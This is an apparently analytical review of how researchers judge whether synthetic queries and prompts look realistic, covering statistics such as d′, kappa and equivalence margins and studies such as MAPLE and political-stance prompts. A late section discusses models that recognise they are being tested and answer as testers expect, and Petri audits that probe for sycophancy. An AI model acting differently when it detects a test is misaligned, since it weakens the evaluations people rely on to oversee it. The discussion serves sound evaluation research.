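The paper emphasizes that raters judged 11 of the 25 synthetic narratives (44%) to be human-written, and it describes synthetic narratives as often indistinguishable from human ones.

The 44% can't be interpreted on its own, because raters who can't tell synthetic items from human ones could call anywhere from none to all of the synthetic items human, depending on how often they choose that label. To measure whether raters can tell the two apart, we also need the share of human items they called human, which was 76% for the TREC raters. If they had seen no difference, they would have called about the same share of both kinds human, but the gap was 32 points.

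### Hits, false alarms and the chance baseline

Signal detection theory has standard terms for this. If raters are asked to spot synthetic items, a hit is a synthetic item they call synthetic, a miss is a synthetic item they call human, and a false alarm is a human item they call synthetic. Raters who can't tell the two apart will have equal hit and false-alarm rates, whatever those rates are, so equal rates are the chance baseline.

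The usual measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the raters cannot tell the two sources apart, and a negative d′ means that they see a difference but mix up which source is which. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) leaves out "not sure" answers and adjusts the counts slightly so that a perfect score does not produce an infinite value. The same method gives a d′ of about 0.8 for the TREC table.

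Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) studied a similar task with longer texts in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine people to say whether a human or GPT-4o had written each of 60 nonfiction articles. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing, and the other five often did.

| Judges | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
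| Upadhyay and colleagues: majority of three raters | 48% | 44% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Russell and colleagues: four non-users | 57% | 43% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues: five frequent users | 93% | 7% | 4% | 3.2 |

The TREC raters and the non-users missed almost the same share of synthetic texts. But the non-users also called about half of the human articles synthetic, so they were close to guessing. The TREC raters were not. (Their figures come from majority votes, which tend to be more accurate than one person's judgments, so each of them alone may have done worse.)

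Upadhyay and colleagues tested the whole table and found a p-value of 0.07, which they describe as no statistically significant difference, with a weak trend. But with only 50 narratives, a result just above the usual threshold is poor evidence that people can't tell the difference. If we drop the three "not sure" verdicts and apply Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, p falls to about 0.04. The data suggest that the raters may have some ability to tell, and a larger study would probably settle the question.

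The same problem affects research on news. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that participants correctly identified truthful AI-written articles as AI-written only 44.6% of the time, which it describes as below chance. But 50% is the right baseline only if participants called half of all articles AI-written, and people often favor one answer. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, participants rated profiles "likely" or "definitely" human-written in 53.8% of their answers, although only half of the profiles were. People who favor "human-written" in this way will identify fewer than half of AI-written texts even if they can't tell the two kinds apart.

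### How well people detect machine-written text

People's accuracy at detecting AI-generated content varies widely between studies. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes one study in which people were right 28% of the time and another in which they were right 78% of the time. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found no significant difference between the scores that 1,054 participants gave to human-written and AI-written news.

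Much depends on the judges. The five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or altered to hide the signs of AI. Their majority verdict was wrong on one. They had received no training or feedback from the researchers. (Training of the usual kind seems to do little. According to the summary of earlier research in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), it raises accuracy only to about 55%.)

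The non-users in that study were nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.03 against 4.39 on a five-point scale. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and believed that humans write more grammatically than models do. The frequent users knew which words models overuse and that people make more grammatical mistakes. The TREC raters' reasons look more like the non-users'. When they mistook a synthetic narrative for a human one, it was often because of its coherent structure, purposeful phrasing and organized flow, which language models produce reliably.

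People who are good at spotting one model's writing can still miss another's. One of the five frequent users spotted at least 87% of the articles from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those from the newer o1-pro. This judge had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer.

When people can't tell two kinds of text apart, the texts may be alike or the people may be overlooking the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations in a study with 3,824 people. Participants read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then saw two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a model. Some had to pick the human answer and others the AI one.

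People found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's. When they had to pick the AI answer, their d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77, and when they had to pick the human answer it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. But the answers themselves remained easy to separate. A simple statistical model that looked at features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the author 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. Most of the clues were still there, and people were not using them well. (GPT-5 was much better than people at the same task.)

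In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to pick the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, and its d′ was −1.11. Genie's annotator may have similarly mistaken some other feature of machine-written text for a sign of human writing.

The wording of the task also matters. In both rounds, people did better when asked to find the AI answer rather than the human one, and with GPT-5 the difference was large. Genie's annotator had to find the human question, which is apparently harder.

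Developers have reason not to rely on an identification test alone, because a search engine or chatbot may respond to features of a query that no annotator notices, such as its length or punctuation, and its score may change as a result.

Most of this research also uses texts much longer than a typical query. The articles in Russell and colleagues' study ran to as many as 1,000 words, and the profiles in Jakesch and colleagues' study ran from 30 to 90. A question like "How many times can I renew a book?" gives a judge almost no evidence of whether a human or an LLM wrote it. We should expect judges to fail to identify who wrote a single short query, even if the synthetic set as a whole is very different from what users send.

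## MAPLE: blind comparisons that include plainly artificial queries as a control

About half of the realism judgments by SCAN's annotators were ties, but we don't know whether the annotators would have noticed an obviously artificial query, because the study didn't deliberately include any.

Laboratories address this problem with positive controls. Before trusting a negative result from a virus test, a technician runs the test on a sample known to contain the virus. If that result is also negative, the test isn't working. In a study of queries, the equivalent is a batch of queries that any competent judge should find unrealistic.

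The human evaluation of MAPLE, a benchmark for scientific search that appeared in August 2026, included plainly artificial queries as a control. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, Wei, Guo and colleagues report that annotators called 78% of pairs a tie when comparing MAPLE's synthetic queries with human-written ones. The control queries were questions that a language model had written without human examples, and annotators chose the MAPLE query over these 88% of the time.

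These ties are better evidence than SCAN's because the annotators clearly could spot some artificial queries. They still don't establish that MAPLE's queries are as realistic as human ones, because the study was small, the control queries were very easy to spot, and the human queries came from the same two datasets as the examples the generator imitated.

### How MAPLE writes a search query

MAPLE tests systems that search for scientific papers. It has 210 target papers, each with about ten queries on its motivation, method or results. The strictest score counts a paper as found only if the system finds it with every one of its queries. The best system placed 98.1% of the papers in its top 20 results for at least one of their queries, but only 15.7% for every query.

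To find out what people might want to know about a paper, the researchers used OpenReview, a website where conferences publish reviewers' comments and authors' replies. They took papers accepted by ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and had a language model summarize each paper's discussion as bullet points. The model then reduced the useful points to short "seeds" in everyday research language. For each seed, a program found the five most similar human-written queries in a small pool and added them to the prompt used to generate the final query.

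In one case, a reviewer mentioned that a system learns from feedback on pairs of trajectories. The resulting query was "Are there papers that learn control policies from pairwise human preferences over trajectories?"

The model was prompted to use the human examples as its main guide to wording, length and specificity, and to write as if the user had never seen the paper. This is meant to compensate for the generator having already seen the answer. Another model then removed the 36.1% of queries that shared too many terms with the paper's title and abstract, leaving 2,095.

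Experts checked 150 of these queries against the full text of the corresponding papers and judged 96.7% relevant. That rate is high for individual queries but less reassuring for a score that requires all ten of a paper's queries to succeed. If 3.3% of queries are irrelevant and these are spread randomly across papers, more than a quarter of papers with ten queries will have at least one irrelevant query.

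### Where the human queries came from

The human-written queries in the comparison came from two earlier datasets. For the first, *LitSearch*, Ajith, Xia and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to write a search question that their own recent conference paper would answer, and kept 246 of the questions. These are not real user queries, since nobody needed the answers and the writers knew which paper they were describing.

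The second source is closer to real use. In *PaSa*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) launched a demo of a paper-search system and invited several AI researchers to try it. They sampled the queries the researchers typed, removed very broad ones such as "video generation," and kept 50. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of their comparison queries came from each dataset.

They also took the generator's examples from these two datasets, and they don't mention setting any queries aside for the comparison. An annotator may therefore have seen a MAPLE query next to one of the human queries used as examples to generate it.

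We can estimate how much overlap to expect. The paper gives two sizes for the pool of examples, 84 and 200. The smaller is probably the one the generator used, because its mix of motivation, method and results queries is much closer to MAPLE's own. If the researchers drew 50 comparison queries at random from all 296 human ones, about 14 would also be in a pool of 84. If they drew only from the detailed queries that suited the benchmark, the overlap would be larger. (These estimates are not the researchers' own, and nor are the other calculations below unless the text attributes them.)

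This overlap makes ties more likely. A generator that closely imitates 84 queries should do well when compared with those same queries, but might do worse against queries from other researchers.

The human-written queries are also a filtered selection, as they were in SCAN. Wei and colleagues describe broad topic queries as "realistic and common," but left them out because too many papers would count as correct answers. Even among detailed queries, MAPLE's are longer, averaging about 24 words compared with about 18 for the author-written ones in LitSearch.

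### The five comparisons

The researchers compared 150 MAPLE queries with three kinds of alternative, using 50 pairs for each: human-written queries, queries that a language model wrote and people then checked or edited, and questions taken directly from a language model. They also compared human-written queries with each of the two machine-written kinds, again using 50 pairs for each.

The annotators were five researchers who had published in machine learning. The interface hid the source of each query. Two annotators independently chose the more realistic query in each pair or called the two equally realistic, and a third settled any disagreement. Realism meant how likely a researcher would be to naturally enter the query into a paper-search system, so the question they answered matched the claim being tested better than SCAN's did.

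The first four columns of figures in this table come from the paper. The last two are estimates, explained below.

| First source vs. second source | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred | Kappa | Chance agreement (estimate) | Raw agreement (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE vs. human | 12% | 78% | 10% | 0.24 | 63% | 72% |
| MAPLE vs. model with human editing | 30% | 58% | 12% | 0.16 | 44% | 53% |
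| Human vs. model with human editing | 26% | 60% | 14% | 0.19 | 45% | 55% |
| MAPLE vs. direct model output | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.78 | 78% | 95% |
| Human vs. direct model output | 82% | 8% | 10% | 0.61 | 69% | 88% |

### What the control adds

Against direct model output, MAPLE's queries won 44 pairs and lost one, and human-written queries won 41 and lost five. The annotators were clearly reading the queries and willing to pick a winner, so the 78% tie rate can't be explained by a habit of calling nearly everything a tie.

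The control was very easy, however. Its questions came from *IRPAPERS* (Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a system can find one page among thousands and answer a question from it. Shorten and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make each question "highly specific to this particular paper." One begins "How does HyDE perform on the Arguana dataset" and then names two rival methods and a scoring metric.

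Nobody looking for papers they haven't read would type that query, because it asks a factual question about a paper the user already knows. An annotator could reject it for that reason without noticing anything artificial about the writing. The control is also an obvious case, so it doesn't show whether the annotators would notice a subtle lack of realism.

The control is also a poor baseline for judging MAPLE's method. Wei and colleagues conclude that their queries are much more realistic than those from direct generation, but the two sets came from different models with different instructions, written for different tasks. They could have tested what the human examples contributed by also running their generator on the same seeds without those examples.

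The human-edited queries make a harder test. They come from the other part of LitSearch, in which GPT-4 turned passages citing a paper into search questions. Ajith and colleagues examined 832 of these and kept 351, discarding those they judged unrealistic or otherwise faulty. MAPLE's queries beat this set 15 to 6, and human-written queries beat it 13 to 7. Neither result is statistically significant by the sign test (p ≈ 0.08 and 0.26). The annotators may have detected a small difference, but 50 pairs are too few to be sure.

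Wei and colleagues also had a language model score queries for specificity and natural wording, and found that MAPLE's queries scored similarly to human-written ones. This adds little independent support, because the scoring guide's example of ideal wording, a query about dense retrievers, is also listed in the paper among the human-written queries in the example pool. The judge's standard therefore came from the same pool of queries that the generator was imitating.

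### Cohen's kappa when most answers are ties

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what we would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators gave the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each answered at random but used each answer as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

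Take the comparison between MAPLE and human queries, and suppose that both annotators used the three answers in the final proportions. Chance agreement is then

0.12² + 0.78² + 0.10² = 0.633

or about 63%, nearly all of it from both annotators saying "tie." A kappa of 0.24 means that they covered 24% of the distance from there to perfect agreement. Raw agreement was therefore about 0.633 + 0.24 × 0.367 = 0.721, or 72%. They gave the same answer on about 36 of the 50 pairs, where chance alone would have produced about 32.

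(These figures are approximate. Wei and colleagues calculated kappa from the first two annotators' original answers, but their percentages include the third annotator's decisions.)

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical benchmark in Bangla, two raters gave the same answer about 90% of the time but had a kappa of −0.011. Each answered "agree" for 95% of the items, so chance agreement was slightly above 90%. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear in simple two-answer cases when one answer accounts for more than about 60% of the items.

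Some researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For MAPLE against human queries it would be about 0.66, which looks far better than the kappa of 0.24. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 assumes a different model of chance and doesn't simply repair kappa. Others defend low kappas. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports 95.1% raw agreement, 93.0% chance agreement and a kappa of 0.29, and argues that the kappa is less misleading.

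The paradox can't fully explain MAPLE's kappa of 0.24, because answers were even more lopsided in the comparison with direct model output, where kappa was 0.78. Chance agreement there was about 78%, higher than in the comparison with human queries, and the annotators agreed on roughly 95% of pairs. A high kappa is harder to reach when one answer is much more common, but annotators can still reach it if they consistently pick out the same exceptions.

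### Similar queries or noisy judgments?

Wei and colleagues interpret the low kappas as a sign that annotators found the sources hard to tell apart. This interpretation is reasonable, if incomplete. If two queries are equally realistic, the occasional vote for one of them is more or less arbitrary, and a second annotator has no reason to repeat it. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, a 2023 paper on extending kappa, quotes earlier statisticians who similarly held that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the items being rated are very alike.

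Noisy judgments could also produce a low kappa. Some MAPLE queries may really be less realistic, but annotators may notice this only some of the time or disagree about what a natural query looks like.

Noise seems to explain at least part of the low agreement. Kappa was lowest, at 0.16, for MAPLE against human-edited queries. The first two annotators agreed on only about 53% of those pairs, compared with 44% expected by chance, so the third annotator had to settle nearly half of them. Yet annotators declared fewer ties than they did against human-written queries, and they favored MAPLE by 15 to 6. If a low kappa meant that the sources were hard to distinguish, this comparison should have had the most ties.

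The votes comparing MAPLE with human queries were not very consistent either. Suppose again that both annotators called 39 of the 50 pairs a tie and picked a winner in the other 11. If they disagreed on 14 pairs, they chose the same winner on at most four. Random answers would produce about one such match. So when one annotator picked a winner, the other usually didn't pick the same one.

Asking each annotator to judge some pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, would help separate the two explanations. If annotators repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, they probably have different ideas of realism. If they can't repeat their own choices, either the differences are too small for them to judge or they aren't judging carefully. The easy control makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

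### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

MAPLE's queries won six pairs against human queries, lost five and tied 39. There is no sign of a difference, but that doesn't show that the two kinds of query are equally realistic. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a study can fail to find a difference because there is none that matters or because the study is too small to detect one.

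To show equivalence, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, which uses a one-sided test against each end of the margin. At the usual 5% level, this gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

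For a pairwise comparison, let *a* and *b* be the shares of pairs won by each side and *n* the number of pairs. The gap is *a* − *b*, and its standard error is approximately

√[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

With *a* = 0.12, *b* = 0.10 and *n* = 50, the standard error is about 6.6 percentage points. The 2-point gap in MAPLE's favor has a 95% interval of roughly −11 to +15 points and a 90% interval of roughly −9 to +13.

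A researcher who had decided in advance that a gap of 15 points either way was too small to matter could claim equivalence. With a margin of 10 points, the result would be what Lakens calls undetermined, meaning that the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. Wei and colleagues set no margin, and choosing one after seeing the interval would not give a valid test, because the margin could be picked to fit the result.

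Some fields have a standard margin. Tomek and colleagues note, for instance, that when regulators compare two versions of a drug, the 90% interval for the ratio between them must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no agreed margin for the realism of queries. A sensible one would depend on how much a given loss of realism changes the scores of the systems under test.

The interval also depends on what annotators meant by a tie. The calculation treats all 39 ties as evidence that the queries were equally realistic. If annotators sometimes chose a tie because they couldn't tell, the interval is too narrow. Without the ties, MAPLE won 6 of 11 pairs, or 55%, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 83%, which is compatible with a strong preference for either side.

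More pairs would narrow both intervals, but they wouldn't remove the overlap between the human queries and the generator's examples. To remove it, the researchers would need human queries that the generator had never been given.

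## Political prompts: realism ranked by people and by models

Some of MAPLE's annotators may have compared synthetic queries with the same human examples the generator was imitating. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping its generator's examples out of the comparison.

The study, published in August 2026, is about measuring a language model's political stance, the side it tends to take on a contested issue. Three people and three language models ranked real prompts and two kinds of artificial prompts for realism, and the people ranked one artificial kind almost as high as the real prompts. Chalkidis then gave both artificial kinds to the same model and got noticeably different measurements of its stance.

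### Three sources of political prompts

Researchers have mostly measured language models' political stances with multiple-choice survey questions, which people rarely type into a chatbot. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead uses templates taken from real writing requests. Four graduate students removed the political issue from each request, along with any words that favored a side, and left the rest unchanged. For example, a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about X," with the misspelling kept. *IssueBench* combines 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each phrased neutrally, positively and negatively, to make about 2.5 million prompts.

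Templates let researchers write the same number of prompts for every issue and every side, but they only work if one issue can be swapped for another without changing the rest of the request. Chalkidis extended the method from requests for writing to requests for information and opinions, and found that most real prompts could not be separated cleanly into an issue and a template.

The study uses three kinds of prompts. One kind consists of real prompts from public logs such as WildChat, for example "Who is to blame for the conflict between Russia and Ukraine?"

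Chalkidis made one templated prompt by taking a user's question, "What is the essence of marriage?", and replacing "marriage" with a filler, a stock phrase for the topic. The result was "What is the essence of the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine?"

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the generated prompts, such as "Can you explain what the Budapest Memorandum was?" The model received a description of the debate, some politically loaded vocabulary and 20 real prompts, called seeds, as examples of how people write.

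Chalkidis made 2,700 prompts of each artificial kind. They covered six topics (immigration, climate change, AI, and the conflicts in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran), three intents (writing, information and opinion) and three user stances (neutral or favoring one of two sides). The 1,313 real prompts from the logs were spread very unevenly across these categories. They included 132 neutral opinion prompts about AI but only one writing request that favored immigration.

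### Why the seeds stayed out

The real prompts that annotators ranked included no seeds, because Chalkidis wanted to know whether the generator could write something another user might have typed. Comparing generated prompts with their own seeds would mostly show that the generator can copy a user.

This is a clear improvement on MAPLE, though the seeds and the comparison prompts still came from the same few websites. It is also unclear how the rule worked for Iran, because the logs contained only four real prompts on that conflict, too few for 20 seeds and a separate comparison group. Real prompts were scarce elsewhere too, so some of the 80 different ones were repeated to fill 120 places.

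### How people and models ranked them

Each of the 120 sets contained one prompt of each kind, in random order, all with the same topic, intent and user stance. This pairing is less strict than SCAN's, which matched prompts to individual sources. Annotators ranked the three prompts by how likely a real person was to type them into a chatbot, and could give tied ranks.

The human annotators were three researchers who work on AI-related topics. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which received each set in a separate conversation so that they couldn't learn to recognize the repeated fillers.

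The annotators' written guidelines listed casual language, typos and missing context as possible signs of a real user, and survey-like phrasing and unusual tidiness as signs of an artificial prompt. They also included a warning that professionals send polished requests. The generator's instructions called for casual writing with informal grammar, which overlapped with the guidelines' signs of a real user. Both worked examples ranked a formulaic prompt last, which may have led annotators to rank the templates lower.

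The table gives each kind's share of first places, with its mean rank in parentheses. A lower rank means more realistic.

| Annotators and intent | Real | Templated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all prompts | 39.2% (1.25) | 24.7% (1.53) | 36.1% (1.26) |
| People, writing | 35.0% (1.27) | 26.7% (1.50) | 38.3% (1.21) |
| People, information | 40.8% (1.21) | 20.8% (1.53) | 38.3% (1.18) |
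| People, opinion | 41.7% (1.28) | 26.6% (1.56) | 31.7% (1.39) |
| Models, all prompts | 39.5% (1.71) | 15.5% (2.26) | 45.0% (1.56) |
| Models, writing | 42.6% (1.69) | 19.7% (2.20) | 37.6% (1.67) |
| Models, information | 50.3% (1.59) | 11.1% (2.36) | 38.6% (1.70) |
| Models, opinion | 25.7% (1.86) | 15.7% (2.23) | 58.6% (1.32) |

Overall, people ranked generated prompts almost as high as real ones for realism and templated prompts clearly lower, but the order of real and generated prompts varied by intent. People found real opinion prompts more realistic than generated ones, with a mean rank of 1.28 against 1.39. For writing and information prompts, the generated ones had slightly better mean ranks. Chalkidis reports no significance test for these gaps, and with about 40 sets per intent, any of them could be due to chance.

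The models ranked the generated opinion prompts first for realism more than twice as often as the real ones. Like Genie's annotator, they apparently detected a difference but misinterpreted it. A developer who used these models to check the realism of opinion prompts would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who asked the people.

### Kendall's W and the agreement figures

Chalkidis measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is designed for several judges ranking the same items. When there are no ties, the formula is

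W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of judges and n the number of items. To find S, we add up the ranks each item received, subtract the average total from each item's total, square the differences and add them together.

Suppose three judges all rank three prompts 1, 2, 3. The totals are 3, 6 and 9, the average total is 6, and S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. W is then (12 × 18) / (9 × 24) = 1, which is perfect agreement. If every prompt instead gets a total of 6, W is 0. Ties require a correction to the denominator, which Chalkidis applied.

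Agreement in the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.65 among the models and 0.21 among the people. Cohen's kappa is zero at chance level, but W averages 1/m when m judges rank at random, which is about 0.33 for three judges. The models' figure is therefore well above chance, and the people's is below it.

The people's W is so low that bad luck over 120 sets is unlikely to explain it. Ties are a more likely explanation. W is undefined when all three judges tie all three prompts, and counting such sets as zero would pull the average down. The paper doesn't explain how it treated them. Whatever the cause, the people's rankings show little sign of a shared idea of realism.

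Ties also complicate Chalkidis's finding that models separate templated prompts from the others more sharply than people do. Templated prompts' share of first places was below that of the top-ranked kind by 14.5 percentage points in people's rankings and 29.5 in models'. But people tied all three prompts in 37% of their rankings and models in only 2%, and the shares suggest that tied prompts split first place. If so, the gaps without these three-way ties are much closer, at about 23 points for people and 30 for models.

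People may have seen no difference in those sets, or they may have used ties because the guidelines encouraged it. One annotator noticed the repeated fillers but decided not to count them against a prompt. The models may have applied the listed cues more literally, since their version of the guidelines left out the advice to follow one's instincts.

### Recovering the topic, intent and stance

In a second task, two people and two models labeled the topic, intent and user stance of 150 prompts, 50 of each kind. Chalkidis compared their labels with the intended ones. For real prompts, the "intended" labels were those Chalkidis had assigned with a language model's help, since nobody could ask the users.

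These are the average values of Cohen's kappa between the annotators' labels and the intended ones.

| | Real | Templated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: topic | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| People: intent | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| People: stance | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Models: topic | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Models: intent | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Models: stance | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

People recovered the intent of generated prompts much better than that of real ones (0.82 against 0.49). Chalkidis considers this a strength of the generated prompts, and it is one in a controlled experiment, but it may also be a way they differ from real use.

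Almost all the confusion was between requests for information and requests for an opinion. One real prompt asked, "Is mass immigration generally beneficial to the host country?" Chalkidis classed such questions as requests for an opinion, but annotators often read them as requests for facts. The user may have wanted either, or never considered the difference. Claude, however, had instructions to keep the intents distinct. A benchmark made only of prompts with clear intents can't show what a model does when it has to guess whether a user wants its view.

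Generated prompts did worst on topic because some never named the conflict they were about, as in "How is the war being covered differently in various countries' media?" Chalkidis treats this omission as a fault to repair, and it would spoil a measurement of stance on one particular war. However, the guidelines had listed missing context as a sign that a real person had written the prompt.

### What happened to the measured stance

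Chalkidis next gave the two artificial sets to GPT 5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The three models that had ranked the prompts then placed each response on a five-point scale between the two sides of its debate. With the middle of the scale set to zero, the average lean can range from −2 to +2.

In neutral settings, where the user is supposed to favor neither side, the average lean was 0.48 points from zero with templated prompts and 0.07 with generated ones. Within the same setting, the two methods differed by an average of 0.42 points. xAI's Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern, with averages of 0.36 and 0.05.

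The largest differences were on climate change and Ukraine, which accounted for 85% of the total difference for GPT 5.4 mini. The average difference on the other four topics was about 0.1. For neutral information requests about climate change, the lean toward urgent action was 1.63 points with templated prompts and 0.39 with generated ones.

Chalkidis blames the fillers. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" takes for granted that there is a problem requiring a response, and the model seems to have gone along with it. This was after Chalkidis had chosen the least suggestive fillers available and had Claude name the conflict in the vague generated prompts. (Annotators did not rank the sets again after these repairs.)

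Templates plausibly overstate a model's leanings, but the generated prompts may understate them. Claude was instructed to request balanced content in its neutral writing prompts. A model that complies with such a request will score near zero, whatever it would have written otherwise. Writing prompts account for about half of the total difference in neutral settings. The question about the Budapest Memorandum, a 1994 agreement on Ukraine's security, also leaves less room to take a side than a question about the invasion itself.

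Real prompts could help settle this, but Chalkidis left them out of the experiment because there were too few. Only 7 of the 54 combinations of topic, intent and stance had more than 50 real prompts. Those seven include neutral information requests about climate change (104 prompts) and Ukraine (82), where the methods differed considerably, so a limited comparison might have been possible. Without it, the study shows that how researchers construct prompts changes the result, but it doesn't show which method comes closer to real use.

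### When a model notices what people miss

Sheahan and Carroll worried that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, for example by giving the answers it predicts the testers want. Prompts that seem realistic to people don't help much with this if the model can still recognize them as tests.

Chalkidis's results give reason to worry about this but don't show it happening. The models that separated out the templated prompts did so because they had been told to look for artificial ones. Nobody checked whether GPT 5.4 mini recognized the prompts as artificial while answering them, or whether that changed its answers.

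A model asked for its opinion can also miss differences that it could learn to spot. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) showed this with simulated shoppers in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants looked for clothes with an AI shopping assistant, and generated another 3,549 with three kinds of simulated user. One followed written instructions, another also saw similar human conversations as examples, and the third was a model trained on the human conversations.

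Without training, a Gemini model correctly classified 57% of conversations as human or simulated, barely better than the roughly 54% it would have scored by always answering "human." After training on labeled examples, it reached 99% on conversations it had not seen. A simple classifier that used only words and pairs of neighboring words reached 92%, so much of the difference was in vocabulary.

Meshi and colleagues used the trained Gemini model, called a discriminator, to score each conversation's human-likeness from 0 to 1. Simulated conversations averaged 0.004, even though the two simulators that drew on human data had looked quite similar to people on measures such as conversation length. In a blog post about the study, also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) mention flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking as signs that distinguished even the best simulators from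 people.

A discriminator can also fail because it was trained on the wrong examples. When Meshi and colleagues trained one only on conversations from the instruction-following simulator, it detected just 4% of those from the simulator trained on human data. A discriminator trained only on the second simulator's conversations detected 96% of the first's. If an old discriminator flags nothing in a new generator's output, that may therefore be only weak evidence that the output is realistic.

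Single queries may be too short for detectors of this kind. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used a commercial detector, Pangram, to check simulated users' opening messages, but to keep the detector reliable it checked only messages of at least 50 tokens (very roughly 40 words). Queries like the Warsaw students' are far shorter.

### Realistic prompts in unrealistic audits

An experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program, described in the LessWrong post *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, suggests that generating prompts a model can't easily tell from real ones may not be enough. Petri is a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays a user and tries to draw out bad behavior from another.

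The researchers first built better prompt generators from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. They took opening prompts from WildChat and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each. The generators then learned, through training or from many examples, to produce a prompt from a description. For each of 100 held-out prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 saw the original and a generated version and tried to pick the real one.

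It mistook the base models' queries for real ones far more often than Haiku's, even when Haiku had also seen many examples. Similarly, *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial detectors often take text from base models to be human but recognize text from versions trained to follow instructions. Generated queries may therefore be recognizable more by an assistant's habits than by anything common to all machine writing. However, the generators did worse on descriptions of 45 coding prompts from one researcher's own work, so their realism didn't fully carry over to another kind of use.

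The researchers then let Petri's auditor call one of these generators while testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They ran ten audits of up to 30 turns for each of five scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the audits with 25 real WildChat conversations in which the user was in an odd or vulnerable situation.

With the generator, Sonnet judged the audit's opening prompt more realistic than the real one in 47% of comparisons, up from 23% and close to the 50% expected by chance, but whole audits did not become more realistic.

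Sonnet's written reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behavior as a giveaway in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still cited harmful subject matter and stories that unfolded too neatly. Harmful subject matter is a poor clue, because Sonnet also cited it as a giveaway in real conversations. Sonnet rarely cited a neat story when it misclassified a real conversation as a test, so the neat stories were probably a weakness of the audits.

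Even the 47% may overstate how realistic the opening prompts were. In tests in March and April 2026, Menon found that Sonnet 4.5 chose synthetic transcripts as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second in a pair. With the order balanced, it still chose them in 28% to 45% of comparisons. Yet when it scored each transcript on its own, every synthetic one scored below every real one. Menon used whole transcripts of technical work, so the figures may not apply to short prompts. The improvement from 23% to 47% is probably real, since the same model judged both conditions, but it doesn't show that the generated prompts were nearly indistinguishable from real ones.

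## CondaQA and DROP: items that researchers preferred and models found easier

Chalkidis gave one model two sets of artificial prompts and got different measurements of its stance, but nobody had asked which set would make a better test. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025) had a language model recreate parts of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA and DROP. They then asked researchers to compare the generated items with the human-written ones and tested five models on both. With invalid generated items excluded, the researchers more often preferred the generated version, and the models mostly scored higher on it.

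These items are test questions and edited passages rather than user queries, and crowdworkers wrote the originals by following guidelines, so the study provides no evidence about how realistic synthetic user queries are. It is still relevant because developers who cite annotators' preferences assume that items people like make a good test, and we can check that assumption against the study's test results.

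### Two benchmarks and their edits

CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. Each question asks about what a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage implies. DROP tests numerical reasoning, such as counting the touchdowns in a football report or calculating the time between two battles.

Both benchmarks also use contrastive edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model is following the text. A model that relies on a superficial pattern may answer the original correctly but get the edited version wrong.

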